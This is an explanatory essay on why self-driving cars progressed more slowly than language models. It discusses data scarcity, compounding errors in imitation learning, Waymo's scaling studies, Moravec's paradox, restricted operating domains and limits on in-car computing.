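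The units in the table are not equivalent. An hour of video takes up far more storage than the text a person reads in an hour, and each labelled nuScenes frame contains about 35 boxes. But much of the video is repetitive, since a car waiting at a red light records almost the same image hundreds of times. The boxes also cover common objects much better than rare ones. The laser data that Sun and colleagues labelled contain about 60,000 separate vehicles but only 620 cyclists.

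Yu and colleagues measured how much narrow training data hurts object detection. They trained a network to find objects in 30,000 daytime images, and its average precision was 30.6% on other daytime images but 23.6% on images taken at other times of day. Training on the same number of randomly chosen images raised average precision at those other times to 26.0%. A language corpus has gaps too, but OpenAI could narrow them by downloading more pages.

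The BDD100K video dataset was the closest thing to a public web corpus for driving. Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the videos, which came with location and motion readings, so a network could learn from the drivers' actions without hand-labeled data. GPT-2's corpus was still about 450 times as long, measured in hours. Public datasets with full sets of sensors have stayed small, and *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a new one of 11.8 hours.

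### Why fleet logs did not fill the gap

Companies had much more data than they published. Waymo's cars had driven about 10 million miles by the end of 2018. That is around 800,000 hours at 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in the dataset Waymo later used for its scaling study. Reading GPT-2's corpus would take less time than that. So a shortage of recorded hours can't be the whole explanation, at least for Waymo.

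One problem was access to driving data. Waymo's public dataset covers at most a few hundred of those miles, so a university group could not test a promising idea on the rest. For language models, anyone could collect web pages as training data, and many groups did.

Labels were another problem. Trained staff drew and reviewed the roughly 12 million laser boxes in Waymo's 6.4 hours. At one second per box, that would take about 3,300 hours, or more than 500 hours of work for each hour of driving. Labellers can instead draw boxes in some frames and let software fill in the frames between, which Caesar and colleagues found worked well in a preliminary analysis. Even if this cut the work tenfold, labelling hundreds of thousands of hours by hand would still be impractical.

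The logs were also poor training data in some respects. Waymo's software drove many of the miles in its logs, and engineers do not usually want a new model to imitate an old one. Human drivers are better examples to imitate, but they rarely drift toward the kerb or end up facing the wrong way, so their logs seldom show how to recover.

### How small mistakes compound

A network that learns to drive by copying people is doing imitation learning. It may copy them almost perfectly in the situations they encounter, but a slight mistake can put it in a situation they never encountered. The network is more likely to make another mistake there because its training data contains nothing similar, and each mistake can take it further from the situations it was trained on.

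Suppose a network makes $T$ decisions and has a probability $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each one, as long as it is in situations that the human drivers also met. In the worst case, it never gets back on track after its first mistake, and every later decision is wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it then spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains. The expected number of bad decisions is

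$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\ \le\ \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\ \le\ \epsilon T^2$$

so the damage can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really do behave this badly.

They also show how corrections help. Let the learner drive, record the situations it gets into, ask an expert what the right action would have been in each, and train again on the enlarged dataset. Repeating this teaches the learner to handle the consequences of its own mistakes. If an expert who took over after a mistake could limit its total cost to $u$ bad steps, the expected cost over the drive is at most

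$$u\,\epsilon\,T$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. The cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive, provided $u$ stays small.

For example, suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, averages one mistake per 10,000 decisions, and takes two seconds to recover from each mistake.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Expected bad decisions if the car never recovers | Upper limit if it recovers in two seconds |
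|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 18 | 1.2 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | about 1,490 | 12 |

Making the drive ten times longer multiplies the damage by more than 80 in the first case and by ten in the second.

Corrections do not help with every mistake. If a car has already hit someone, no expert can restore the earlier situation, and $u$ may be as large as the rest of the drive. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can ask the expert for advice. Collecting corrections on real roads is also dangerous, since someone has to let a half-trained network make mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested their method in two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros.

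The derivation isn't specific to cars. A language model also continues from its own earlier words, and Ross and colleagues cite an example of errors compounding this way in sequence prediction. Compounding alone therefore can't explain why language advanced faster. However, a chatbot's user can notice a bad reply and start again, and the web contains many examples of people correcting each other, while a log of careful driving contains few recoveries from mistakes. Robotics researchers still face compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common remedy in which a robot carries out several actions before running its network again, so it makes fewer decisions that can go wrong.

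### How ChauffeurNet learned from invented mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, December 2018) describes an experimental Waymo driving network whose errors compounded. The researchers trained it on up to 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days at the wheel. The task was easier than driving from camera images because a separate perception system drew the scene from above, with the road, traffic lights and other road users as simple shapes, and the network only had to plot the car's path for the next two seconds.

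Pure imitation was still not enough. The network sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it when there was room to pass. It could also learn the wrong cue for stopping. Drivers slow down before a stop sign, so a network that sees the car's recent movements can learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. Such a network predicts recorded stops very well, but it never begins to slow down when it drives. To address this, the researchers hid the car's past movements in half of the training examples.

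The researchers altered recorded drives to teach the network to recover from mistakes. They moved the car up to half a metre off its recorded path in each direction, turned it by as much as 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, which was useful because the real logs contained no collisions for the network to learn from. The researchers added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and in a random half of the examples they switched off the reward for imitation so that the penalties had more influence.

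They then tested different versions of the network in simulation, with 20 variations of each difficult situation. The version that only imitated never recovered after starting off-centre on the approach to a curve. Adding the invented mistakes let it recover in half the variations, and the full version recovered in all of them. The full version hit the parked car about 10% of the time, and the others about half the time, though in some variations the car was approaching too fast for any driver to get round the parked one. A simpler version coped better than the full one with a slow car ahead. Twenty variations is a small test.

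On 10,000 recorded examples, however, the pure imitator predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the full version did, even though it drove far worse. The recordings were an open-loop test, so they did not capture how each action changes the next situation, as it does in closed-loop driving. A language model's test score can mislead in the same way, but the problems a misleading score hides are more dangerous in driving.

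Waymo's researchers also ran the network in a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs, but they said it could not yet fully compete with conventional planning software. Their work shows that data about mistakes can be worth more than additional data about good driving, but not that 60 days of data was enough of either kind.

### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo answered part of that question in 2025 with about 300 times as much driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, all with a human safety driver in control. They cut the recordings into 541 million overlapping examples. In each example, a network receives five seconds of history and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The networks represent movement as a series of tokens and choose the next one much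 as a language model chooses a word, so the rest of the recording provides the correct answers.

The researchers trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable weights, at seven levels of computing. They found a scaling law, a regular relation between a model's error and the resources used to train it. With $C$ for the amount of computing, the loss followed

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + L_\infty$$

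The first term is a power law, which shrinks by the same proportion each time computing doubles. The second is a floor that more computing does not remove. Language models follow a similar law, and its appearance in driving counts against Piekniewski's claim that deep learning does not scale. However, Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the floor reflects how unpredictable people on the road are or comes from their study's use of overlapping examples and only a basic description of each scene.

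With a fixed amount of computing, engineers can train a large network on few examples or a small one on many. At each of seven levels of computing, the researchers tried a range of network sizes and looked for the one with the lowest loss. The best network size grew in proportion to $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples to $C^{0.44}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing. A company with ten times the computing should therefore make its network about 4.3 times larger and use about 2.8 times as many examples.

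The best driving networks were also small, with about one-fiftieth as many weights as a language model that makes the best use of the same computing. Since the computing used in training depends roughly on the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data it processes, the smaller driving network needs far more data to use the same amount. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs many examples to see enough unusual ones, and because driving may require more spatial reasoning but less stored knowledge than language does. The small size suits a computer that has to fit in a car, but it makes the shortage of driving data more serious.

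The researchers then tested whether lower loss meant better driving. They gave the networks a route and let them control a car in 30-second simulations, with ten decisions a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute increased. In ChauffeurNet, the better predictor was the worse driver, but the two results can both be right because ChauffeurNet's versions had different training goals, while Waymo's later networks differed mainly in scale.

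Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* presents the closed-loop result as a sign that more data and computing can improve driving in the real world. That is plausible, but the study measured simulated driving, and it counted slow trips as failures along with crashes, so the result is hard to translate into safety. The study also tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a power law for failures, as Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge.

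In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained some networks only on the movements of other road users and tested how well they predicted the Waymo car's movements. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of human driving in the Waymo itself. Every car passes many others, so this could add a lot of useful data. However, the observed vehicles were all near a Waymo, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

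### AlphaFold and internet video as tests

AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind protein program that did so well in the 2020 contest, is a good test of the idea that AI progressed faster in language than in driving because language had more data. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories, fewer than the number of labelled frames in Waymo's public dataset. Its success suggests that the number of labelled examples alone doesn't explain why driving lagged.

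AlphaFold 2 could also learn a lot from each example, because each structure gives the positions of hundreds or thousands of atoms. DeepMind could also use huge databases of protein sequences whose structures nobody knew. These unlabelled sequences contain clues about structure, because parts of a protein that tend to change together across related species are often close together in the folded shape. In one self-supervised part of the training, the network filled in hidden parts of related sequences. DeepMind also had an earlier version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and used the more reliable parts of those predictions as extra training data.

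Scientists had been depositing protein structures in a public archive since the 1970s, so DeepMind did not need its own laboratory. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given protein, which does not change in response to the prediction, so its errors do not compound as they can over a long drive. DeepMind also designed the network around the geometry of proteins, which probably mattered a great deal. The simple data explanation therefore fails. A better one depends on whether a field has data that anyone can use, how much a system can learn from each example, and whether the data cover the situations that the system's own mistakes lead to.

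Internet video could provide some of the training data that driving lacks. It is plentiful, needs no hand labels to train a network that predicts the next frame, and includes crashes and floods that a test fleet may never record. It could be used to train a world model, a network that generates what would happen next in a scene, ideally in response to a driver's actions. Baniodeh and colleagues discuss an earlier driving world model by Hu and colleagues (2023), which was trained on only 4,700 hours of driving. The video it generated improved with scale, though this may not lead to better driving.

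In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce camera images and laser readings of rare events. In 2018, Bansal and colleagues could invent driving mistakes for ChauffeurNet to train on only because its input was simple drawings, and they expected doing so to be difficult with raw sensor data. A good world model removes that obstacle, but a driving network trained in one could also learn the model's errors. If simulated pedestrians always get out of the way, for example, the network could learn to drive as if real ones will too.

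Poutine's win in Waymo's contest is only indirect evidence that video would help, because the model's earlier training included text as well as images. A more direct test would train two networks on the same driving logs, one of them already trained on internet video, and compare their failures in closed-loop simulation. Repeating this with different amounts of driving data would show how many hours of logs the video could replace. If it replaced most of them, the shortage of driving data would look like a temporary problem that was solved earlier for language. If it replaced few, fields that need records of physical actions and their consequences could face the same shortage, even with plenty of text and video on the web.

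## Physical skill, open roads and Moravec's paradox

A shortage of recorded actions may explain why machines have been slow to learn physical tasks. The roboticist Hans Moravec offered an older explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a passage reprinted in *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024), he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" at perceiving and moving. AI researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. If it explains why self-driving cars were late, the delay is poor evidence about AI progress on essays, programs or proofs, which a machine can produce without eyes or limbs.

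### Why seeing might be harder than reasoning

Animals have competed for about a billion years to act quickly and correctly on incomplete information from their senses. Moravec argued that this competition left the sensory and motor parts of the human brain with a vast store of knowledge about the physical world. People draw on it without noticing, so seeing and walking feel easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it feels hard mainly because humans are still bad at it. On this view, it is harder to build a machine that matches people at catching a ball than one that matches them at checkers, because human skill at catching is far more developed.

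The early robots gave Moravec good reason to think so. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled that the reasoning programs of the early 1970s performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had chess machines that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable. He estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

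### Two opposite conclusions about driving

Brooks called driving a "very low bound" on general AI, meaning that most of what such an AI must do is much harder. But Christiano, reasoning from Moravec's paradox, thought driving could easily be at least as hard for a machine as engineering or science, because evolution made humans excellent at perceiving a scene and reacting quickly.

Brooks and Christiano disagree less than it seems. Brooks's inclusion argument holds however hard driving is, because a general AI would have to be able to drive. Christiano's view contradicts only the words "very low", but those words matter to anyone using driving to predict AI progress in other domains. If Brooks is right about them, machines should drive long before they do research, whereas on Christiano's view research could easily come first.

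An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad before any driverless service reached ten American cities. This favours Christiano only somewhat, because it compares a measure of capability with a measure of deployment.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts the paradox but goes further than Christiano, arguing that something could be intelligent without any knowledge of the physical world. Difficulty with driving would then place no limit on that kind of intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that how impressive a skill looks in a person is a poor measure of how hard it is to build into a machine. Its example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant because most people are bad at chess, though programmers can now fairly easily write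 a program that beats him.

Moravec's own figures give Brooks some support. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that following a road takes about 100 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which by his conversion is about the brainpower of a housefly. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, 30,000 times as much. However, Deep Blue's designers relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, and following a road is only a small part of driving.

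### What the early road demonstrations showed

Driving needs much less physical skill than most robotics. A driver controls direction and speed, while even the three-fingered robot hand that Moravec admired in 1991 had nine joints. A hand also has to grip objects without crushing or dropping them, while a car mostly has to avoid touching anything but the road. The slow progress of robots is therefore only partly relevant to self-driving cars.

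Engineers also got cars to steer themselves surprisingly early. In the 1987 autobahn run that Brooks remembered, a research van called VaMoRs reached 60 miles an hour and covered more than 12 miles, according to InsideEVs. Two longer drives followed in 1995, one by Carnegie Mellon across the United States and one by Ernst Dickmanns's group from Munich to Odense, Denmark. Dickmanns's website, Dyna-Vision, gives figures for both.

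| Drive | What the computer did | What it did not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| VaMoRs, Bavaria, 1987 | Steered, accelerated and braked for over 12 miles | Deal with traffic, since the road had not opened |
| Navlab 5, United States, 1995 | Steered for about 98% of more than 5,000 km | Control speed |
| VaMP, Munich to Odense, 1995 | Controlled steering and speed at up to 180 km/h, with a longest unbroken stretch of about 160 km | Spot distant obstacles at top speed, which the safety driver did |

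These drives are strong evidence that controlling a car was never the main obstacle, but much weaker evidence that perceiving a busy street is easy. VaMoRs drove on an empty road, and the 1995 drives were mostly on highways, where traffic moves in one direction and pedestrians are rare.

They also show how far a good demonstration can be from a product. VaMP averaged only about 9 kilometres between resets, though it carried out more than half of them without human help. Waymo's cars drove nearly 18,000 kilometres per disengagement in California in 2018. If we count only the resets that needed a person, reliability improved by about three nines in 23 years, a much slower pace than the two years per nine that Karpathy guessed for his team at Tesla. The comparison is very rough, because a reset isn't the same as a disengagement and Waymo drove on harder roads.

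Learner drivers already have years of practice at seeing, which weakens another argument against Moravec's explanation, that people learn to drive in tens of hours while an engineer or scientist studies for years. Gurevich and Blass quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of visual information, some 50 times the amount of text used to train a large language model at the time. A 17-year-old has been awake for perhaps 87,000 hours, so 50 hours of driving lessons add less than 0.1% to that total.

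LeCun's comparison probably overstates the advantage, since much of what a child sees is repetitive. Someone learning to program also brings 17 years of experience to the first lesson. Even so, a person can learn to drive in a short course because they already know most of what they need, and a car's software starts without most of that knowledge.

### Whether the failures were failures of sight

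If Moravec's explanation is right, self-driving cars should fail mainly at perception. Engineers usually divide the software's work into perceiving what is around the car, predicting how those things will move, and planning what the car should do. The share of failures at each stage would test the explanation well, but those shares depend on how investigators assign blame, because a mistake at one stage can cause mistakes at later ones.

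In Tempe, for example, Uber's software misclassified Elaine Herzberg, failed to predict her path and then suppressed hard braking, so an investigator could reasonably count the crash under any of the three headings.

The evidence from other cases is mixed. The simplest version of Waymo's ChauffeurNet often hit a parked car even though a separate system handled its perception, so planning was hard in its own right. The school bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 depended on seeing whether the bus's signals were active, but the human remote assistant also got that wrong, despite having evolved perception. These cases are too few to show what share of the delay in self-driving came from perception, but they make it unlikely that perception was the only cause.

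A better test would be to replay recorded failures, correcting one stage of the software at a time. Engineers could replace the software's view of the scene with an accurate one drawn by hand and check whether the car still failed. If it did, they could also replace its predictions with what the other road users really did. If the car failed even then, the fault would be in its planning.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) applied a similar idea to visual puzzles in the style of ARC, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. Its two-stage method separates seeing a puzzle from reasoning about it. In one set of 38 errors, 32 came from misreading the pictures and six from faulty reasoning. This fits Moravec's paradox well, since much of the difficulty in a test of abstract reasoning was perception. It also shows that a task's name can mislead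 people about which ability limits a machine's performance.

### Criticism of the paradox

People were already discussing and disputing the idea before Moravec's book. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that recognition, which humans share with animals, was very difficult.

Narayanan (2026) gives the most detailed recent criticism in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it seems true because of the tasks AI researchers find interesting. Researchers seldom discuss the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or the many that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. They talk instead about football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and web search, which is the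 reverse.

Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Tasks that are hard for people are then equally likely to be easy or hard for machines, so human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty. But if we ignore the 200 tasks on which people and machines agree, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and the paradox seems to be a general rule. A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, attributes the paradox to a similar bias, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

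Driving may be among the examples because of this kind of selection. It became a favourite case because self-driving cars were late. If GM's robotaxis had arrived in 2019, writers would probably have used some other task to illustrate the paradox.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on what animal brains could already do, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can acquire without that foundation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with fully specified rules, such as stacking blocks. The imaginary student in Gurevich and Blass's dialogue has a simpler objection: he doesn't believe that slow, deliberate thinking is intrinsically easy.

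Computer vision is Narayanan's best counterexample to Moravec's paradox. Researchers used to cite it as proof of the paradox, but stopped after deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning had existed since the 1980s, and the improvement came once researchers began training networks on graphics chips. No one could have used a task's place in evolutionary history to predict in 2010 that the breakthrough was two years away, or to predict in 2018 when cars would drive themselves.

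This criticism damages the paradox as a forecasting rule. It does less damage to the narrower point Christiano needed, that a task easy for humans may not be easy for machines. The early robots that could barely pick up blocks are enough to show this.

### A world without a complete list

Narayanan puts more weight on whether a domain is closed or open. Chess is closed because its rules specify every piece, every legal move and its effect. There are too many positions to list, but a program can generate any of them from the rules. A software test suite is also closed because it contains a fixed set of checks that a program either passes or fails.

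A road has no such rulebook, because traffic law covers what people should do but doesn't list what may appear on the road or how it will behave. The AI pioneer John McCarthy illustrated the problem with the example of crossing a river by rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however many conditions someone writes down, another person can always think of one more.

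Reasoning can fail in an open world even when a system has no body and nothing to steer. In April 2024, Gurevich and Blass asked Google's Gemini how many animals there would be if someone put two of one kind and three of another in a closed space. Gemini answered five, and gave the same answer when they asked how many there would be a month later. The arithmetic was right, but by then some of the animals might have eaten the others, died or had young. Gemini did better when they tried again in early May, so the limit was not permanent.

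Both physical and mental work can be open or closed. A robot welding identical car bodies does physical work in a nearly closed world, while a lawyer does mental work in an open one. Driving may therefore be a better guide to AI progress in law than in welding. Narayanan notes that a machine can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately test which are good, as it can with chess moves.

### How companies make the road smaller

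Waymo and its rivals put cars into service before the cars could handle every road and condition. They did this by restricting the cars to an operational design domain, a defined set of places and conditions in which they are designed to drive.

| Limit | What it makes easier | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed map | Finding lanes, kerbs and traffic lights | Roadworks or a moved sign |
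| Set area | Testing the same streets repeatedly | New people and objects on those streets |
| Weather limits | Seeing lane markings and distant objects | A change in the weather during a ride |
| Chosen road types | Ruling out some hazards, such as cross traffic | Rare obstacles, often at high speed |

A map narrows what self-driving software has to detect. The map shows where a traffic light should be, so the software mainly has to identify whether the light is red, amber or green. Without a map, it would first have to detect whether there is a light anywhere in view. The software can also focus on whatever doesn't match the map, which will usually be the cars and people.

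Restricting speed helps in another way. Brooks wrote in 2019 that most planned deployments were in closed worlds where a confused vehicle could simply stop. The distance a car needs to stop, once it starts braking, is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is how hard it brakes. At a firm 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 12 metres from 25 miles an hour and about 84 metres from 65. A freeway has fewer kinds of hazard than a city street, but the car must recognise them from nearly seven times as far away. Stopping isn't always safe either, as the people stuck among more than 100 stationary robotaxis in Wuhan found out.

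Factory robots faced similar problems earlier. According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), most commercial mobile robots followed signal wires under the floor, a 1960s technique that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install and confined the robots to fixed routes. Later models used walls and bar codes instead, but specialists had to program each part of a route. Some of these robots ran faultlessly for years because engineers repeatedly fixed the most frequent remaining failure. But a blocked corridor easily confused them, and most buyers lost interest when they learned how much it cost to change a route.

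Restricting a system's environment can therefore make it reliable without making it worth buying. Robotaxi companies are in a better position than the factory suppliers because thousands of passengers can share the cost of mapping a city. Waymo's growth from one metropolitan area in 2020 to 14 cities in 2026 suggests that the cost of adding a city is bearable, at least for a company with Waymo's backing. Brooks expected cities to restrict the environment further by changing their roads to suit the cars, and thought that would take a long time.

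### What recent robots can and cannot do

Forecasts for robots other than cars have also repeatedly been too optimistic. In 1991 Moravec expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. In a 1998 preface he admitted that household robots were the big exception to his successful near-term predictions, and added, "this time for sure!" Brooks notes that engineers have been building humanoid robots since Waseda University's WABOT-1 in the early 1970s. This record fits Moravec's paradox, but recent results suggest that movement is no longer always the harder part.

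In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in the training data. Because every kitchen is different, this is modest progress toward robots that can work in unfamiliar environments.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested robots on tasks that combine movement with common sense. One task required the robot to pick up an object by a particular part. The success rate roughly doubled when the researchers counted any successful grasp, and they concluded that the robots could often grasp but failed at the reasoning. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a particular part is also a smaller target to see and reach. Another test, in which the robot had to keep track of which of two mugs was the right one, separates reasoning from physical skill more clearly. The researchers attributed the shortfall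 on that test to memory and reasoning.

*Skeptic* (2026) separates finding a method from carrying it out. AI agents worked out how a robot could do seven household tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove, and saved what they learned in a library of skills. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, failed every trial with its own library but succeeded in 97.7% of trials with a library made by Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5.

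The small model's agents had often given up after wrongly declaring a step impossible. When the researchers removed those claims and made the agents try three different strategies before giving up, success rose only to 2.6%, all of it from one task. The small model could get the robot to make the right movements once it had good instructions, but it could not discover those instructions itself. This is the reverse of what a simple reading of Moravec would suggest.

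Seven tasks with a fixed list of goals are still much closer to a board game than to driving on a street, and a 97.7% success rate is below two nines (99%). Moravec found that factory customers rejected robots that failed more than once in six months. A household robot doing 20 tasks a day would need a success rate of about 99.97% to meet that standard. At 97.7%, it would fail about every two days.

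## Computing limits inside the car

Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model in the household-robot experiment, runs in a data centre, where it can use many large chips at once. A self-driving car has to carry its own computer, power it from the car's battery and compute each answer in a fraction of a second. A reader of Paul Christiano's post about his lost bets suggested that these limits held cars back. Engineers can often improve a neural network by making it bigger, and language models had plenty of room to grow. Tesla's networks had to run on a small, efficient chip in the car, so Tesla could not make them ten times larger, let alone a thousand times. If this explains the delay in self-driving, the delay is poor evidence about any AI that can run in a data centre.

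### A tenth of a second

In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a self-driving car should take in a new view of the road at least every 100 milliseconds and finish processing it within 100 milliseconds. They chose this limit to beat human drivers, whose fastest possible reactions take 100 to 150 milliseconds. Drivers usually need about 600 milliseconds to react when they expect an interruption and 850 when they don't.

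| Delay | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (proposed limit) | 1.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 0.85 seconds (surprised driver) | 9.5 m | 25 m |
| 5 seconds (a slow chatbot reply) | 56 m | 145 m |

The limit is stricter than matching human drivers requires. A car that took half a second to react would still be faster than most drivers, so its networks could be several times slower than the limit allows, though not a thousand times slower.

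A car also has to meet the deadline consistently. At ten views a second, a delay that affects one view in 10,000 happens about every 17 minutes. Lin and colleagues therefore judged computers by their near-worst times as well as their averages.

### Speed at the cost of power

Lin and colleagues built a driving system from published programs that detected objects, tracked them and located the car on a stored map. On an ordinary server processor with 16 cores, the near-worst time to process one view was 9.1 seconds, in which a car at 65 miles an hour travels 264 metres. Perception and locating the car took almost all of the processing time, while planning its path took about half a millisecond.

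Graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel, solved the speed problem. They cut the near-worst time for detecting objects from 7.7 seconds to 14 milliseconds, and the fastest combination of chips processed a whole view in 16 milliseconds.

Each of the system's eight cameras needed its own copy of the computing hardware, and most versions with graphics chips drew more than 1,000 watts in total. The computer had to sit in the passenger cabin, because other parts of a car can reach 105°C. Without extra cooling, a 1,000-watt computer would warm the cabin by 10°C in a minute, and an air conditioner uses about 77 watts to remove 100 watts of heat. Lin and colleagues estimated that a system running entirely on graphics chips would cut the range of a Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car, by up to 12%. More specialised chips kept the loss under 5%.

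They also found one way that computing power limited accuracy. In earlier research, doubling the image resolution had raised one network's accuracy from 80.3% to 87.4%. Some of the systems could process full HD video in time, but none could manage the next resolution up. This is a real limitation of a small computer, though going from 80.3% to 87.4% adds only about 0.2 of a nine.

### Tesla's computer and the range calculation

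Tesla set itself a tighter limit. Its new computer had to use less than 100 watts and fit into cars Tesla had already sold, according to a 2019 presentation by Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues. It had two identical chips, each with two neural-network accelerators capable of 36.8 trillion operations a second. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, the whole computer used 72 watts, and each chip could have at most 8 GiB of memory. Both chips processed the same sensor data and planned independently, and a safety system compared their plans before the car acted. The second chip therefore protected against faults but did not let Tesla run a larger network.

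More powerful computers than Tesla's were available. MIT Technology Review's *Tesla says its new self-driving chip will help make its cars autonomous* reported that Tesla's board had less than half the processing power of Nvidia's equivalent. In *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, Nvidia, which had an obvious interest, took Tesla's work on a successor as a sign that the new computer was not enough.

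The reader of Christiano's post estimated what a bigger computer would do to a Tesla's range. The example assumed a 55 kWh battery that lasts ten hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, which means the car uses about 5.5 kilowatts. If the computer uses $P_c$ and the rest of the car uses $P_d$, then

$$\text{share of range lost} = \frac{P_c}{P_c + P_d}$$

The reader used 36 watts, the figure for one chip. The table uses 72 watts for the whole computer and treats the 5.5 kilowatts as power for everything else. The last column adds the 77% for cooling.

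| Computer | Energy over ten hours | Share of the battery | Range lost | Range lost with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 W (Tesla, 2019) | 0.72 kWh | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 720 W (ten times) | 7.2 kWh | 13% | 12% | 19% |
| 7,200 W (a hundred times) | 72 kWh | 131% | 57% | 70% |

If the computer drew a hundred times the power, it would use more than a full battery in ten hours. The car could still drive, but its battery would run flat after little more than four hours, even without the power used for cooling.

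Slow traffic makes the losses worse, because the computer uses power for as long as the trip lasts. New Atlas quoted Musk's example of a one-kilowatt computer in a car going 12 miles an hour. At that speed the rest of the car needs only about three kilowatts, so the computer takes a quarter of the range. This mattered to Musk because he expected robotaxis to work mostly in cities.

A tenfold increase in the computer's power use would be a serious drawback in a car for sale, but a robotaxi company could probably manage by charging its cars more often. A hundredfold increase would be impractical for almost anyone. More computing doesn't require a proportional increase in power, however. Tesla reported that its 2019 computer ran the same software 21 times as fast as its predecessor while using about 25% more power.

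Energy use could also matter for a very large fleet. MIT News' *Computers that power self-driving cars could be a huge driver of global carbon emissions* reported an estimate that a billion driverless cars, each with an 840-watt computer and driving for an hour a day, would produce about as many emissions as the world's data centres did at the time. The underlying study, *Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2023), found that if about 95% of vehicles were autonomous, each computer would have to use less than 1.2 kilowatts to keep emissions below the 2018 level for data centres in 90% of its scenarios. If computing workloads doubled every three years and electricity became cleaner only at the current rate, hardware efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years to hold emissions at that level in 2050. These emissions are a good reason to want efficient computers later, but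 they can't explain why small test fleets were late.

### What GPT-3 would need in a car

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Even at one byte each, they would take up about 20 times the memory of one of Tesla's 2019 chips. Speed would be a problem too. GPT-3 uses all its weights to produce each token, and the chip could read about 68 billion bytes a second from memory, so reading the weights once would take 2.6 seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour would travel 75 metres before the first token appeared.

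A data centre avoids this by spreading the model across several chips. It can also process many users' requests together, reading the weights once for all of them. GPT-3's users could also wait a few seconds for an answer. A car has only its own next decision to make, and Bannon and colleagues designed their chip to process one input at a time. A car could send its camera images to a data centre, but it would still need a way to drive when the connection failed. Lin and colleagues rejected streaming maps to the car for the same reason.

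So nobody could have put GPT-3 in a 2019 Tesla. This would explain the delay only if driving needed a network of that size.

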